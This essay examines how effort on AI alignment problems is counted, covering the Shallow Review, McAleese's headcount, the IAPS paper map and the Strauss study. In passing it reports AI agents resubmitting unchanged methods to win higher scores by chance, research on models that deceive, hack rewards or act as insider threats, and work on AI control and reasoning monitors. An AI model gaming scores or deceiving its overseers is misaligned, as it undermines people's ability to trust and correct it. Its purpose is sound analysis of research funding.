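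Doubts about whether Dalrymple's plan would work don't justify the zero, because the compilers' rule asks what an agenda would help with *if it succeeded*. A commenter on his post doubted that anyone could formally check a model of the world, because there would be too many possible states and actions. Dalrymple answered that he did not expect existing methods to scale well either, and that building a good enough framework for modelling the world might be the hard part. But to defend the zero, the compilers would have to argue that a working system of this kind would still not help with plans too complex to understand, which is difficult to believe.

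So the zero is probably false. Correcting it would raise the share of listed problems with at least one agenda from 12 out of 13, or 92%, to 100%. Both figures measure coverage of one researcher's list, not of alignment problems in general. The Shallow Review calls the problems "noncanonical" and describes them as the core challenges in one particular view of the field. In its entry for a group that studies how simple models learn, the 2024 edition lists a problem that is not one of the 13, which is that nobody knows how to determine an advanced AI system's goals or values.

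### Whether help "if it succeeded" is effort

Assuming that each agenda will succeed has some merit, because a count of effort should not depend on results. A laboratory that spends ten years on a drug has worked on the disease even if the drug fails. Most alignment agendas are also far from finished, so a compiler who waited for results would have little to count.

But an agenda's possible benefits can extend far beyond what its researchers study, so under this rule one sufficiently ambitious plan can make a list of problems look fully covered. Dalrymple offers an answer to all 13 problems, and a compiler who accepted his claims would give Guaranteed-Safe AI 13 assignments instead of five. Every problem would then have at least one assignment, and the total would rise from 128 to 136, even though nobody had done any more research.

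Some of Dalrymple's answers avoid a problem instead of solving it. For example, his whole answer to the danger that humanlike minds may not be safe is to avoid relying on them for transformative tasks. If Safeguarded AI worked, this problem might matter less. But its success wouldn't show when a humanlike AI system is safe, and it would be odd to count research on formal proofs as work on that question.

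The rule can also miss relevant work. Alex Altair, who tries to define ideas such as agency mathematically, asked the compilers of the 2024 edition to remove a problem from his entry. He explained that his research is meant to help people understand most of these problems, not solve them, so that other agendas can solve them more effectively. The compilers replaced the problem with his explanation. His agenda then counted toward none of the problems, although it might eventually help with several.

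Even if every assignment were correct, the totals would be a poor measure of the amount of work, because each assignment counts the same regardless of the agenda's size. "Aligning to context", a proposal to fit AI systems to good human practices instead of a fixed set of goals, has five assignments and an estimated five full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one person employed full time). Reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, has an estimated 100 to 200 FTEs but only two assignments, so it adds less than half as much to the totals.

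One partial remedy is to split the credit, as the publication score for proteins does when an abstract mentions several genes. If agenda *i* is assigned to *n*ᵢ problems, each of those problems gets 1/*n*ᵢ of it:

split count of a problem = sum of 1/*n*ᵢ over the agendas assigned to it.

Weighting each agenda by its number of outputs before splitting it roughly accounts for size. The three problems with exactly three agendas show how much the choice matters. The last three columns are calculated from the entries in the *Shallow Review*.

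| Problem | Agendas | Agendas, split | Outputs, unsplit | Outputs, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating with superintelligences over values | 3 | 0.87 | 21 | 6.3 |
| Safety of humanlike minds | 3 | 1.03 | 31 | 10.1 |
| Someone else deploying first | 3 | 2.50 | 11 | 9.5 |

For example, three agendas are assigned to the problem of someone else deploying first: defence against poisoned training data, harm reduction for models that anyone can download, and AE Studio's search for overlooked ideas. Only the first is also assigned to one other problem, so it counts as half, and the split count is 1/2 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. The agendas have 3, 5 and 3 outputs respectively, so the unsplit total is 11 and the split total is 3/2 + 5 + 3 = 9.5.

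The website shows the three problems as equal. If we count agendas and split each one's credit equally among its problems, the problem of someone else deploying first gets nearly three times as much attention as negotiation over values. It gets about half as much if we count outputs without splitting credit. Splitting credit equally is an assumption, since researchers rarely divide their time evenly among the problems their work might help with. All of these figures also depend on the compilers' guesses about which problems belong to which agenda.

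### Comparing one edition with another

Comparing yearly editions might reveal neglect by showing which areas shrink or grow, but the number of links also depends on how thoroughly the compilers search. The total rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have brought the 2025 total to about 360. Most of the other 440 links probably came from a more thorough search. The compilers also spent about two hours on each entry, up from one.

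The compilers also rebuilt the categories in 2025. The 2024 edition separated research on understanding existing models from research on controlling them, and gave many organisations their own entries. In the 2025 edition, the main division was between "black-box" methods, which work with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which look inside it. The compilers grouped agendas more by type of solution and less by the people leading them. They added sections on training data, on written specifications of how models should behave, and on systems of several AI models, and gave evaluations a top-level section. They also tried clustering the papers with software, but the results were poor.

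These changes could produce a false trend. At least nine entries in the 2024 edition list the problem that people could not negotiate with superintelligences as equals, but only three do in 2025. Some of the work has different labels, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that researchers lost interest. Simplex, a group that studies what structures a model must track to predict the future, had its own entry in 2024, which listed only this problem. In 2025 its researchers appear under a wider entry on the structure of models' internal representations, which lists two other problems instead. The entry for activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, went from five problems to one, losing the negotiation problem among others, but it still had 15 outputs in 2025.

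A fair comparison would require sorting the papers from both years into the same categories and assigning the problems by the same rule. The compilers have published their data and code, so this is possible for 2025, but re-sorting could not recover papers that the less thorough 2024 search missed. The 2025 edition also includes no research from 2026. In a reply under the post, one compiler said they were thinking of replacing the yearly edition with a version updated in real time. That would keep the list more current, but readers could follow changes in effort only if the compilers also kept dated copies and a record of every change to the categories.

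## Counting people: Stephen McAleese's tally of safety organisations

A count of outputs depends partly on how often researchers publish, but a headcount does not. In the LessWrong post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, with another 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

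McAleese, who also had no list of alignment problems, listed organisations and gave each a founding year, a research category and a number of FTEs.

### From a list of organisations to a total

McAleese used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for organisations, and then visited their websites. He checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and its recent research to estimate how many staff it had. He calls the final number "an intuitive guess".

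His original table had 70 technical organisations and a stated total of 645 FTEs, of which 620 were at organisations still active in 2025. A commenter noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30 and revised the totals to 629 listed and 604 active. The remaining 69 rows do add up to 629. (The original rows added up to 649, so the first total was slightly wrong even apart from the repeated entry.)

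McAleese also fitted growth curves to the years since 2010 and got annual growth of 24% for organisations and 21% for FTEs. But he had no staff numbers for most of those years, so he assumed that each organisation had had its current number of staff every year since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 FTEs in the table, so it adds 30 FTEs to the 2010 total. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 would have guessed that it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

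If the early totals are too high, the curve makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese's separate estimates of 300 FTEs in 2022 and 604 in 2025 imply growth of about 26% a year. However, he included more organisations the second time, so part of that increase comes from a wider search, as with the links in the Shallow Review.

### One category per organisation

Each organisation has one category, and all of its staff count towards it. Adding up the rows of the corrected table gives these totals:

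| Category | Organisations | FTEs | Share of FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 16 | 200 | 32% |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | 19% |
| Evals (tests of AI systems) | 3 | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of large language models | 15 | 87 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 3 | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 5 | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations | 4 | 18 | 3% |
| AI control | 2 | 11 | 2% |
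| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | 11 | 2% |
| Eight smaller categories | 9 | 30 | 5% |

McAleese puts all 40 FTEs he lists for Anthropic under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, though the company's researchers also work on other subjects, such as training methods. Moving those 40 FTEs to another category would reduce interpretability from 122 FTEs to 82, and from 19% of the total to 13%. (The percentages are the same with the original total of 645.) The classification of this one company could therefore change interpretability's share by six percentage points, which is more than the whole share of reinforcement learning safety.

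The true figure for interpretability could also be higher than 122. In a comment, McAleese mentions Google DeepMind's interpretability team as an example of the staff he includes, but he counts all 30 of the company's FTEs under miscellaneous research. The UK AI Security Institute accounts for 50 of the 100 FTEs in evals, although it also has an alignment research agenda. Moving those 50 to another category would cut the share for evals from 16% to 8%.

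Small categories are even harder to interpret. AI control has 11 FTEs, 10 at Redwood Research and one at Luthien. Anyone who studies control at another organisation counts towards that organisation's category, so control could look more neglected than it is. Scalable oversight has no category, and McAleese gives it as an example of miscellaneous research. The miscellaneous category is the largest, with nearly a third of the FTEs, and it provides almost no information about which problems those people work on.

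McAleese could have divided each organisation's staff among several categories, but he would have had to guess the divisions as well as the totals. Commenters already doubted some of his totals. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by the low numbers for Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Why estimates of the field's size differ

McAleese and the Shallow Review counted different kinds of work. The review gives 500 or more FTEs for iterative alignment "in some sense", which would be over 80% of McAleese's 604 active FTEs. That share is impossible given the rest of his table, where the four frontier laboratories (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) have only 90 FTEs between them.

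The two estimates include different people. McAleese says he counts teams that work full time on technical AI safety or interpretability. The Shallow Review counts the post-training teams at most laboratories, which teach models to follow instructions. Their work is alignment research in the "task reliability" sense, but someone mainly worried about an AI takeover could reasonably leave most of it out.

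If none of the 500 people are already in McAleese's table, adding them would bring the total to 1,129 FTEs and lower interpretability's share from 19% to 11%.

A 2026 count of laboratory staff differs from McAleese's by even more. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese gives a total of 85 FTEs for the first three and does not list xAI.

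The gap is widest for OpenAI, which has roughly 200 safety staff according to Mentat and 15 according to McAleese. Hiring over six months is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference. A broader definition could, because Olson does not define a safety role, and red-teaming, content moderation and policy jobs might all qualify. Replacing McAleese's 85 with 373 would raise his active total from 604 to 892. But Mentat's figures are second-hand and Olson does not disclose a counting method, so the figures are better evidence of how much definitions matter than of how many alignment researchers the laboratories employ.

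### Researchers outside safety organisations

A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many academics work on technical safety outside such organisations, some of them full time without calling it AI safety. The commenter added that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly use the label. The table listed 10 FTEs for the commenter's own centre, which the commenter estimated had 18.

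McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field. He would miss, for example, a language model researcher who splits their time between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks. He said he might add an "other" category for such people, and asked for the names of missing organisations. An "other" category would make the total more accurate, but it would not show which problems those researchers study. The corrected table lists one Chinese university group, led by Yaodong Yang at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

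The tally also overcounts, because some employees of safety organisations do other work. The table of non-technical organisations lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a commenter who works there thought that perhaps a quarter were relevant to governing highly advanced AI. The commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI expected the missing people to outnumber those wrongly included.

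Another commenter tried to use McAleese's revisions to estimate how many people his count missed. In 2022, McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new figure for 2016 was over 100. If each update adds organisations that had already existed for years, the latest count is probably missing some too. The commenter calculated an undercount of 50–100%, which would mean a field of about 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

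McAleese confirmed that he had added organisations, but he had also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. An organisation founded in 2015 that has 10 FTEs today would therefore count as one FTE in 2015 under the old method and as 10 under the new one. The change of method would have raised the 2016 figure even if he had found no new organisations, so the commenter's range is probably too high. There is still good reason to think the tally is too low, but no reliable way to tell by how much.

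These omissions probably affect some problems more than others. McAleese's tally includes several organisations with a single FTE, such as Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI, but it could easily miss a ten-person university group that studies how models withstand attacks and calls its subject machine learning. The tally therefore probably overstates the share of effort going to subjects that only self-described safety researchers study.

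### Research by AI agents

A headcount also leaves out AI agents, which now do part of the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026; Anthropic and UC Berkeley) tested agents on mitigating ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score).

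Five agents, each running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and submit the model for scoring. The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

fraction achieved = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

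The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They proposed 1,601 methods in total. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

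How much research the agents did depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Fifty agents working for 48 hours would put in 2,400 hours, which is 300 eight-hour days, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, the 2,400 hours cost as much as 64 hours of human work, or eight days, excluding the cost of the computers that trained the small models. McAleese's method would leave the agents out of the count because they do not appear on an organisation's team page.

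None of these figures measures how much the agents contributed. Their methods were often similar, and 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 methods for cheating, mostly because the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Agents' work could make neglect harder to see on problems without clear tests. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard for people to check. Agents could then make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and everyone would wrongly believe that the research had succeeded. Counting agents' hours as effort would make such a problem look well studied. The danger is smaller in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, because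 they chose the benchmarks in advance and tested the results in several ways.

Agents can already do some of the post-training work counted in the Shallow Review's estimate of over 500 FTEs. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent had optimised for that audit, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

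It is unclear how much agents add to safety research across the field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, up from less than one before June. The figure covers all research, including infrastructure, and OpenAI gives no separate number for safety. People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

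Agents are unlikely to spread evenly across alignment problems. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also describe scalable oversight as hard to supervise, which makes it less suitable for this kind of automation.

Suppose that ten people work on each of two equally important and tractable problems, and only the first has benchmarks. If agents add 3.1 workdays for each human workday on the first problem and none on the second, and an agent's day counts the same as a person's, the work on the first rises from 10 units to 41. The second problem's share of the work falls from 50% to about 20%, but its share of the headcount stays at 50%. With logarithmic returns, an extra day of work would be worth about four times as much on the second problem as on the first. An agent's day is probably worth less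 than a person's, so the real difference would be smaller, but it would not show up in McAleese's tally.

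## Counting laboratory papers by safety approach: the IAPS map

McAleese's tally allowed one category per organisation, so all of Anthropic's safety staff counted towards interpretability. A laboratory's papers are easier to categorise than its staff, because each paper has its own subject. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 by safety approach. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, released the map in September 2024.

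Governments and philanthropists who fund safety research can waste money on work that companies will do anyway. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted to know what companies were already studying and which subjects they would probably continue to neglect. Their counts describe past papers, but they also made a forecast that can be checked against later publications.

Delaney and colleagues counted research on "safe AI development", meaning technical work on building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This category is broader than alignment. It includes work to stop a model from helping someone design a biological weapon, even though a model that helped would be doing what its user wanted. They left out research on correcting systems after deployment, on technical tools for AI governance, and on protecting the wider world in which AI systems operate.

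### Eleven approaches, listed before the count

Delaney and colleagues chose their categories before counting papers, so a category could end up with none. They drew on seven main research agendas and taxonomies published between 2016 and 2024, consulted experts, and settled on 11 approaches.

The first version of the map had 61 papers:

| Approach | Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Using people's preferences in training, even when people struggle to judge a model's outputs | 21 | 34% |
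| Mechanistic interpretability | Translating a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 17 | 28% |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Testing models for dangerous capabilities or tendencies | 7 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing any tendency of AI systems to gather power | 3 | 5% |
| Safety by design | Looking for kinds of AI that are safer than today's by construction | 2 | 3% |
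| Honest AI | Making systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Building simple models that show deception or other worrying behaviour, in order to study it | 1 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reducing risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Unlearning | Making models less capable at some dangerous tasks | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Making models less dangerous even if they are misaligned | 0 | 0% |

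The map sorts papers by approach rather than by problem, and some approaches serve the same end. Delaney and colleagues list interpretability as one way to find out whether a model is honest, but they give it its own category because researchers usually discuss it separately. The two papers under honest AI are therefore only part of the work on whether models deceive people.

The categories also differ in breadth. Enhancing human feedback includes both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer, and debate between AI systems. Companies already used RLHF in their products, while debate was still speculative. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the methods closest to use, because these would benefit them sooner and more reliably. Debate could therefore be short of researchers even though it belongs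 to the largest category on the map, and the category's 34% share would not show the shortage.

### What the search missed

Delaney and colleagues read through the three companies' websites for links to relevant research. They also wrote a program to search arXiv for papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author who listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They then checked the results by hand.

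A bug in their code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version. The corrected version has 80 papers, so the first left out nearly a quarter of them. Enhancing human feedback rose to 31 papers, or 39% of the total. Interpretability rose by two papers to 19, but its share fell from 28% to 24%. The other nine categories together rose from 23 papers to 30.

The fault had little effect on the overall distribution, since the two largest categories together held about 62% of the papers both before and after the correction. It mattered more for the smallest categories. The corrected version has two empty categories instead of three, so one of the original zeros was false. The share of the 11 approaches with at least one paper rose from 73% to 82%. Controlling untrusted AIs still had no papers.

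Fixing the code could not recover papers that the search was not designed to find. Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the map that October in *IAPS*, a LessWrong post. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated in a comment that the data missed about half of his company's interpretability output for the period. He listed three missing papers and two more that would qualify under a looser definition. He considered a looser definition fair because Delaney and colleagues had been generous with the "enhancing human feedback" category, which seemed to include almost any paper on further training that mentioned aligning a model.

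Conmy also named two Google DeepMind blog posts that he thought were as good as the "Circuit Updates" in Anthropic's count. Delaney replied that Anthropic called "Circuit Updates" a paper on its website, and that he preferred to let each company decide what counted as one. A company could therefore raise its count by calling more of its work papers.

Delaney accepted that the missing papers were a limitation of the method, but he did not add them. Neither search had found them, and adding only the papers one reader happened to know would have treated the companies inconsistently. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to protect the comparison between companies, but it left a known gap in the data. Searching for the work of named researchers at all three companies would have been more consistent, and the Shallow Review later did something similar with its list of about 120 people.

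Including all seven of Conmy's items would raise interpretability from 24% of the corrected total to 30%. It would have a larger effect on the comparison between companies, lowering Anthropic's share of interpretability papers from 71% in the first version (12 of 17) to 50%. Delaney and colleagues suggested that the high interpretability count might reflect Anthropic's particular values and history more than incentives that all the companies share. The missing papers make that explanation less convincing.

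The zero for multi-agent safety also reflects a gap in the search. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that they missed work Google DeepMind had published on the subject, such as *Melting Pot 2.0*, a 2023 update to a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems. Its title contains none of the search terms. Google DeepMind staff also contributed to two other relevant papers that year. With these three papers, multi-agent safety would have had as many as power-seeking had in the first version. Senior people at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took an interest in the area. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds this research.

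Joint work with universities and other outside groups is also hard to assign. IAPS counted a paper with an outside first author only if one of the companies published it on its website. Stein-Perlman later built his own *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, partly from the IAPS data. He mostly ignored collaborations, which he called "pretty bad", and warned that his spreadsheet was unreliable.

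### One category for each paper

When a paper fitted several categories, Delaney and colleagues assigned it only to the one that fitted best. The total therefore counts no paper twice, whereas adding up the lists in the Shallow Review counts some papers twice. However, a paper adds nothing to the counts for the other subjects it covers.

Two papers that Conmy queried show how much room there is for judgement. GPT-4o had provisionally labelled both as interpretability. Delaney and colleagues reviewed its labels and moved one paper, on how to detect agents, to safety by design. They moved the other, in which one model learns to write solutions that another can check, to enhancing human feedback. In the first version, safety by design had only two papers, so moving a single paper in or out would change its count by half.

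The count for model organisms of misalignment depended even more on such choices, because the category had only one paper. Delaney and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function under power-seeking, but note that it overlaps with model organisms. Moving one paper like this from power-seeking to model organisms would have doubled the count for model organisms and cut the count for power-seeking by a third.

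A paper count also gives a minor result the same weight as a major advance. Stein-Perlman called counting papers crude for this reason, and because it can miss valuable research that is not a paper. He planned to have safety researchers score each paper on his own list so he could compare the quality of the companies' work as well as the quantity. He gave up, largely because he expected trouble finding people willing to score the papers.

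### Research that companies do not publish

Delaney and colleagues regard unpublished research as a potentially serious limitation and give several reasons why a company might not publish its safety work. Some methods make a model more capable as well as safer, so publishing them would help competitors. Publication could also give useful information to hostile governments or to people looking for ways around a model's safeguards. Sometimes the staff don't want to spend time writing a paper.

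These reasons apply more to some subjects than others. Interpretability is relatively safe to publish, and good papers help a company recruit. Details of a defence against hostile inputs may help attackers defeat it, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness is less neglected than its count suggests. Suppose the companies had published only half of their robustness papers and all of their other work. With the unpublished papers included, the first version would have had 16 robustness papers out of 69, and robustness's share would have been 23%, not 13%. The reported shares of all the other approaches would therefore have been too high.

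To allow for this, Delaney and colleagues considered what a company would gain from each kind of research. They looked at the company's reputation with customers and possible recruits, at regulation, and at whether the research would make its AI systems more useful. The table gives their reasoning for six of the approaches.

| Approach | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that the law may forbid | Much more helpful models |
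| Robustness | Fewer embarrassing failures | Proof of reliability where safety is critical | Use in higher-stakes settings |
| Honest AI | More trust | Little pressure in the near future | More dependable models |
| Multi-agent safety | Weak, because it is unclear whom to blame for failures | Weak, for the same reason | Growing as more AI agents enter use |
| Model organisms | Possible public alarm | Possible new rules and legal liability | Little |
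| Safety by design | Little public attention | Hard to require by law | Little for current systems |

A low count is likely to be roughly right if a company has little to gain from a subject, because the company is probably not doing much secret work on it. If the company has a lot to gain, the count may leave out unpublished research. Honest AI is the clearest example, because a company that found a way to make its models more truthful might prefer not to tell its competitors.

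This method can suggest which counts are too low, but not by how much. It also leaves out the values of a company's leaders and staff, who may want to do safety research that brings no commercial benefit. Delaney and colleagues noted that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. But they omitted values because it was unclear which subjects those values would favour, and because rising financial stakes might make the companies more driven by profit.

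The problem of unpublished work has probably grown since. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes companies as increasingly keeping their findings internal. A search for papers would also miss some public research. According to the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, much of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, the reports of about 60 pages that it publishes with new models.

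### Testing the forecast

Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and did not expect companies to gain much more reason to study them. They concluded that these three approaches might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities. In the first version, they wrote that companies would not become "more incentivized" to pursue the three. In the corrected version, they changed this only slightly, to "much more".

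The Shallow Review lists each company's research for the year to 30 November 2025. The lists include more than papers, so their totals cannot be compared with the IAPS counts, but they allow a rough test of whether a company published anything on a subject.

For model organisms, the forecast looks wrong. OpenAI's list includes *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies models that generalise from narrow misbehaviour. Anthropic's includes a paper that tests lie-detection methods on "a diverse suite of dishonest models". Both study worrying behaviour in models that have it. Anthropic's list also includes a study of how language models could become "insider threats". This would count under the wider description in the IAPS summary table, "simple demonstrations of AI deception or other concerning behaviors". It might not count under the stricter IAPS definition given later,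 which requires researchers to have deliberately built the model to show the behaviour.

Someone who applied the original rules strictly could still defend the forecast. Those rules allow only one category per paper, so the lie-detection study might go under honest AI and the OpenAI paper under interpretability, since it looks for the internal features behind the misbehaviour. The count for model organisms would then stay low even if the companies were regularly building and studying such models. Because of this weakness in the rule, a low count would give a funder little reason to think that companies were ignoring the approach.

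Delaney and colleagues had partly anticipated this result, noting that Anthropic researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue even though the work seemed to be against a company's interests. They gave this possibility little weight because their analysis of incentives left out values. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post also questioned the claim that companies would avoid the subject for fear of regulation. If researchers tried to produce misaligned models and found it difficult, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than feared and would reduce the need for new rules. So whether the research threatens a company depends on what the company expects to find.

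The forecast for multi-agent safety has held up better, though the evidence is thin. Google DeepMind is the most informative case, because Delaney and colleagues cited its earlier work on the subject. None of the 14 outputs on its 2025 list has a title about interactions between AI systems. But the IAPS search missed *Melting Pot 2.0* because of its title, and the Shallow Review also relied partly on a few search phrases, so this count of zero could also be wrong. Meta, which the IAPS map did not cover, has an output on its list about training agents together to collaborate for safety.

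Google DeepMind's list also has no papers on formal proofs of safety or on alternatives to deep learning. The nearest candidate for safety by design is MONA, a training method meant to reduce reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not intend. Delaney and colleagues treated an earlier paper by MONA's lead author, on agents that respect particular constraints, as relevant to safety by design. If MONA qualifies on the same grounds, Google DeepMind published one paper on the approach in 2025.

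Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to study some approaches somewhat more, including honest AI if the technical results were promising. This category included studying a model's written reasoning to check its honesty. At least four of Google DeepMind's 14 outputs in 2025 fit the category: two on monitoring written reasoning, one on detecting deception, and one on training models to resist sycophancy and attempts to bypass their safeguards. In the first version of the map, the three companies together had two such papers in 31 months.

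Work on controlling untrusted AIs, for which the map had counted no papers, also increased. By 2025, Anthropic had a team for it, and the Shallow Review listed all three companies among those working on it. The reader who questioned the argument about regulation also asked why control was not on the list of approaches likely to stay neglected, given that it had no papers and the IAPS analysis found little reason for companies to study it. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would take it up if outside researchers showed that it was promising, since it didn't conflict with the companies' interests. The prediction was right, but it depended on a judgement about how the research would develop as well as on the three incentives.

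### Neglect by companies and neglect by the field

An approach that companies ignore may still have many researchers elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues list Guaranteed Safe AI as one of three lines of work under safety by design, and they point out that the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had put £59 million into it. A funder who knew only that companies had published two papers on safety by design might think nobody was paying for it.

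Bogdan Ionut Cirstea made a similar point about unlearning in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post. He had not counted, but he would not have been surprised if outside researchers had published more papers on unlearning alone than the three companies had on all the approaches together. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the main early paper on control, replied that counting papers was not a good way to compare the two groups, though he thought outside research was competitive with the companies' own.

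Safety by design also includes agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization mathematically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of its main supporters, had moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time. If that judgement was right, the low count of papers reflects poor tractability, and it would be a mistake to fund this work because companies do not. Delaney and colleagues deliberately did not assess how promising each approach is, whether it could do harm, or who is best placed to pursue it, and they warn that their map therefore cannot identify good funding opportunities by itself.

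An approach can need outside funding even if companies publish many papers on it. Safety evaluations were the fourth-largest category in the first version, and companies had strong reasons to work on them because regulators were starting to require them. But a company that designs its own tests may make them too easy, and so may a contractor that wants the company's business. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought independent evaluations could be worth funding by governments and philanthropists, however much work the companies were doing.

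## Counting laboratory papers by risk: the Strauss study

Strauss and colleagues looked for research on harms from AI products already in use, which Delaney and colleagues left out of their map. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

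The study's main result is that only 4% of the companies' papers deal with high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medical care and misinformation. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is easy to misread and depends on short lists of keywords.

### Collecting and sorting the papers

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, where Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic and incomplete data for OpenAI, so they added research from the two companies' websites, some of it from the IAPS dataset. The two maps therefore share some data. They did not search Meta's website by hand, and they warn that they probably underestimate the companies' research as a result. They also excluded system cards, although OpenAI's cards discuss the risk that a model will persuade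 people.

They identified safety research in two steps. First, they kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "control" and "evaluation". This removed only about half of the papers, since machine learning researchers use many of these words whatever their subject. A language model from OpenAI then judged whether each remaining paper really concerned safety or reliability. It assigned each one that did to a single category, with a written justification:

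- testing and evaluation;
- alignment before deployment;
- risks and model traits after deployment;
- ethics and bias;
- safety of AI agents, alone or together;
- interpretability and transparency;
- policy and governance;
- privacy and security.

The working paper calls this language model o3-mini in one place, o4-mini in another and 4o-mini in a third. These are different models and could classify borderline papers differently, so anyone repeating the study would need to find out which one Strauss and colleagues used. Delaney and colleagues reviewed every category by hand, which is manageable for 80 papers but much harder for thousands.

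The language model also put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment and other headings, although these topics belong under risks after deployment according to the definitions it received. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted such papers separately with a keyword search.

### Dividing the credit for joint papers

Many papers have authors from several institutions. The IAPS map counted a joint paper either in full or not at all, whereas Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors:

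an institution's credit = its authors on the paper ÷ all authors on the paper.

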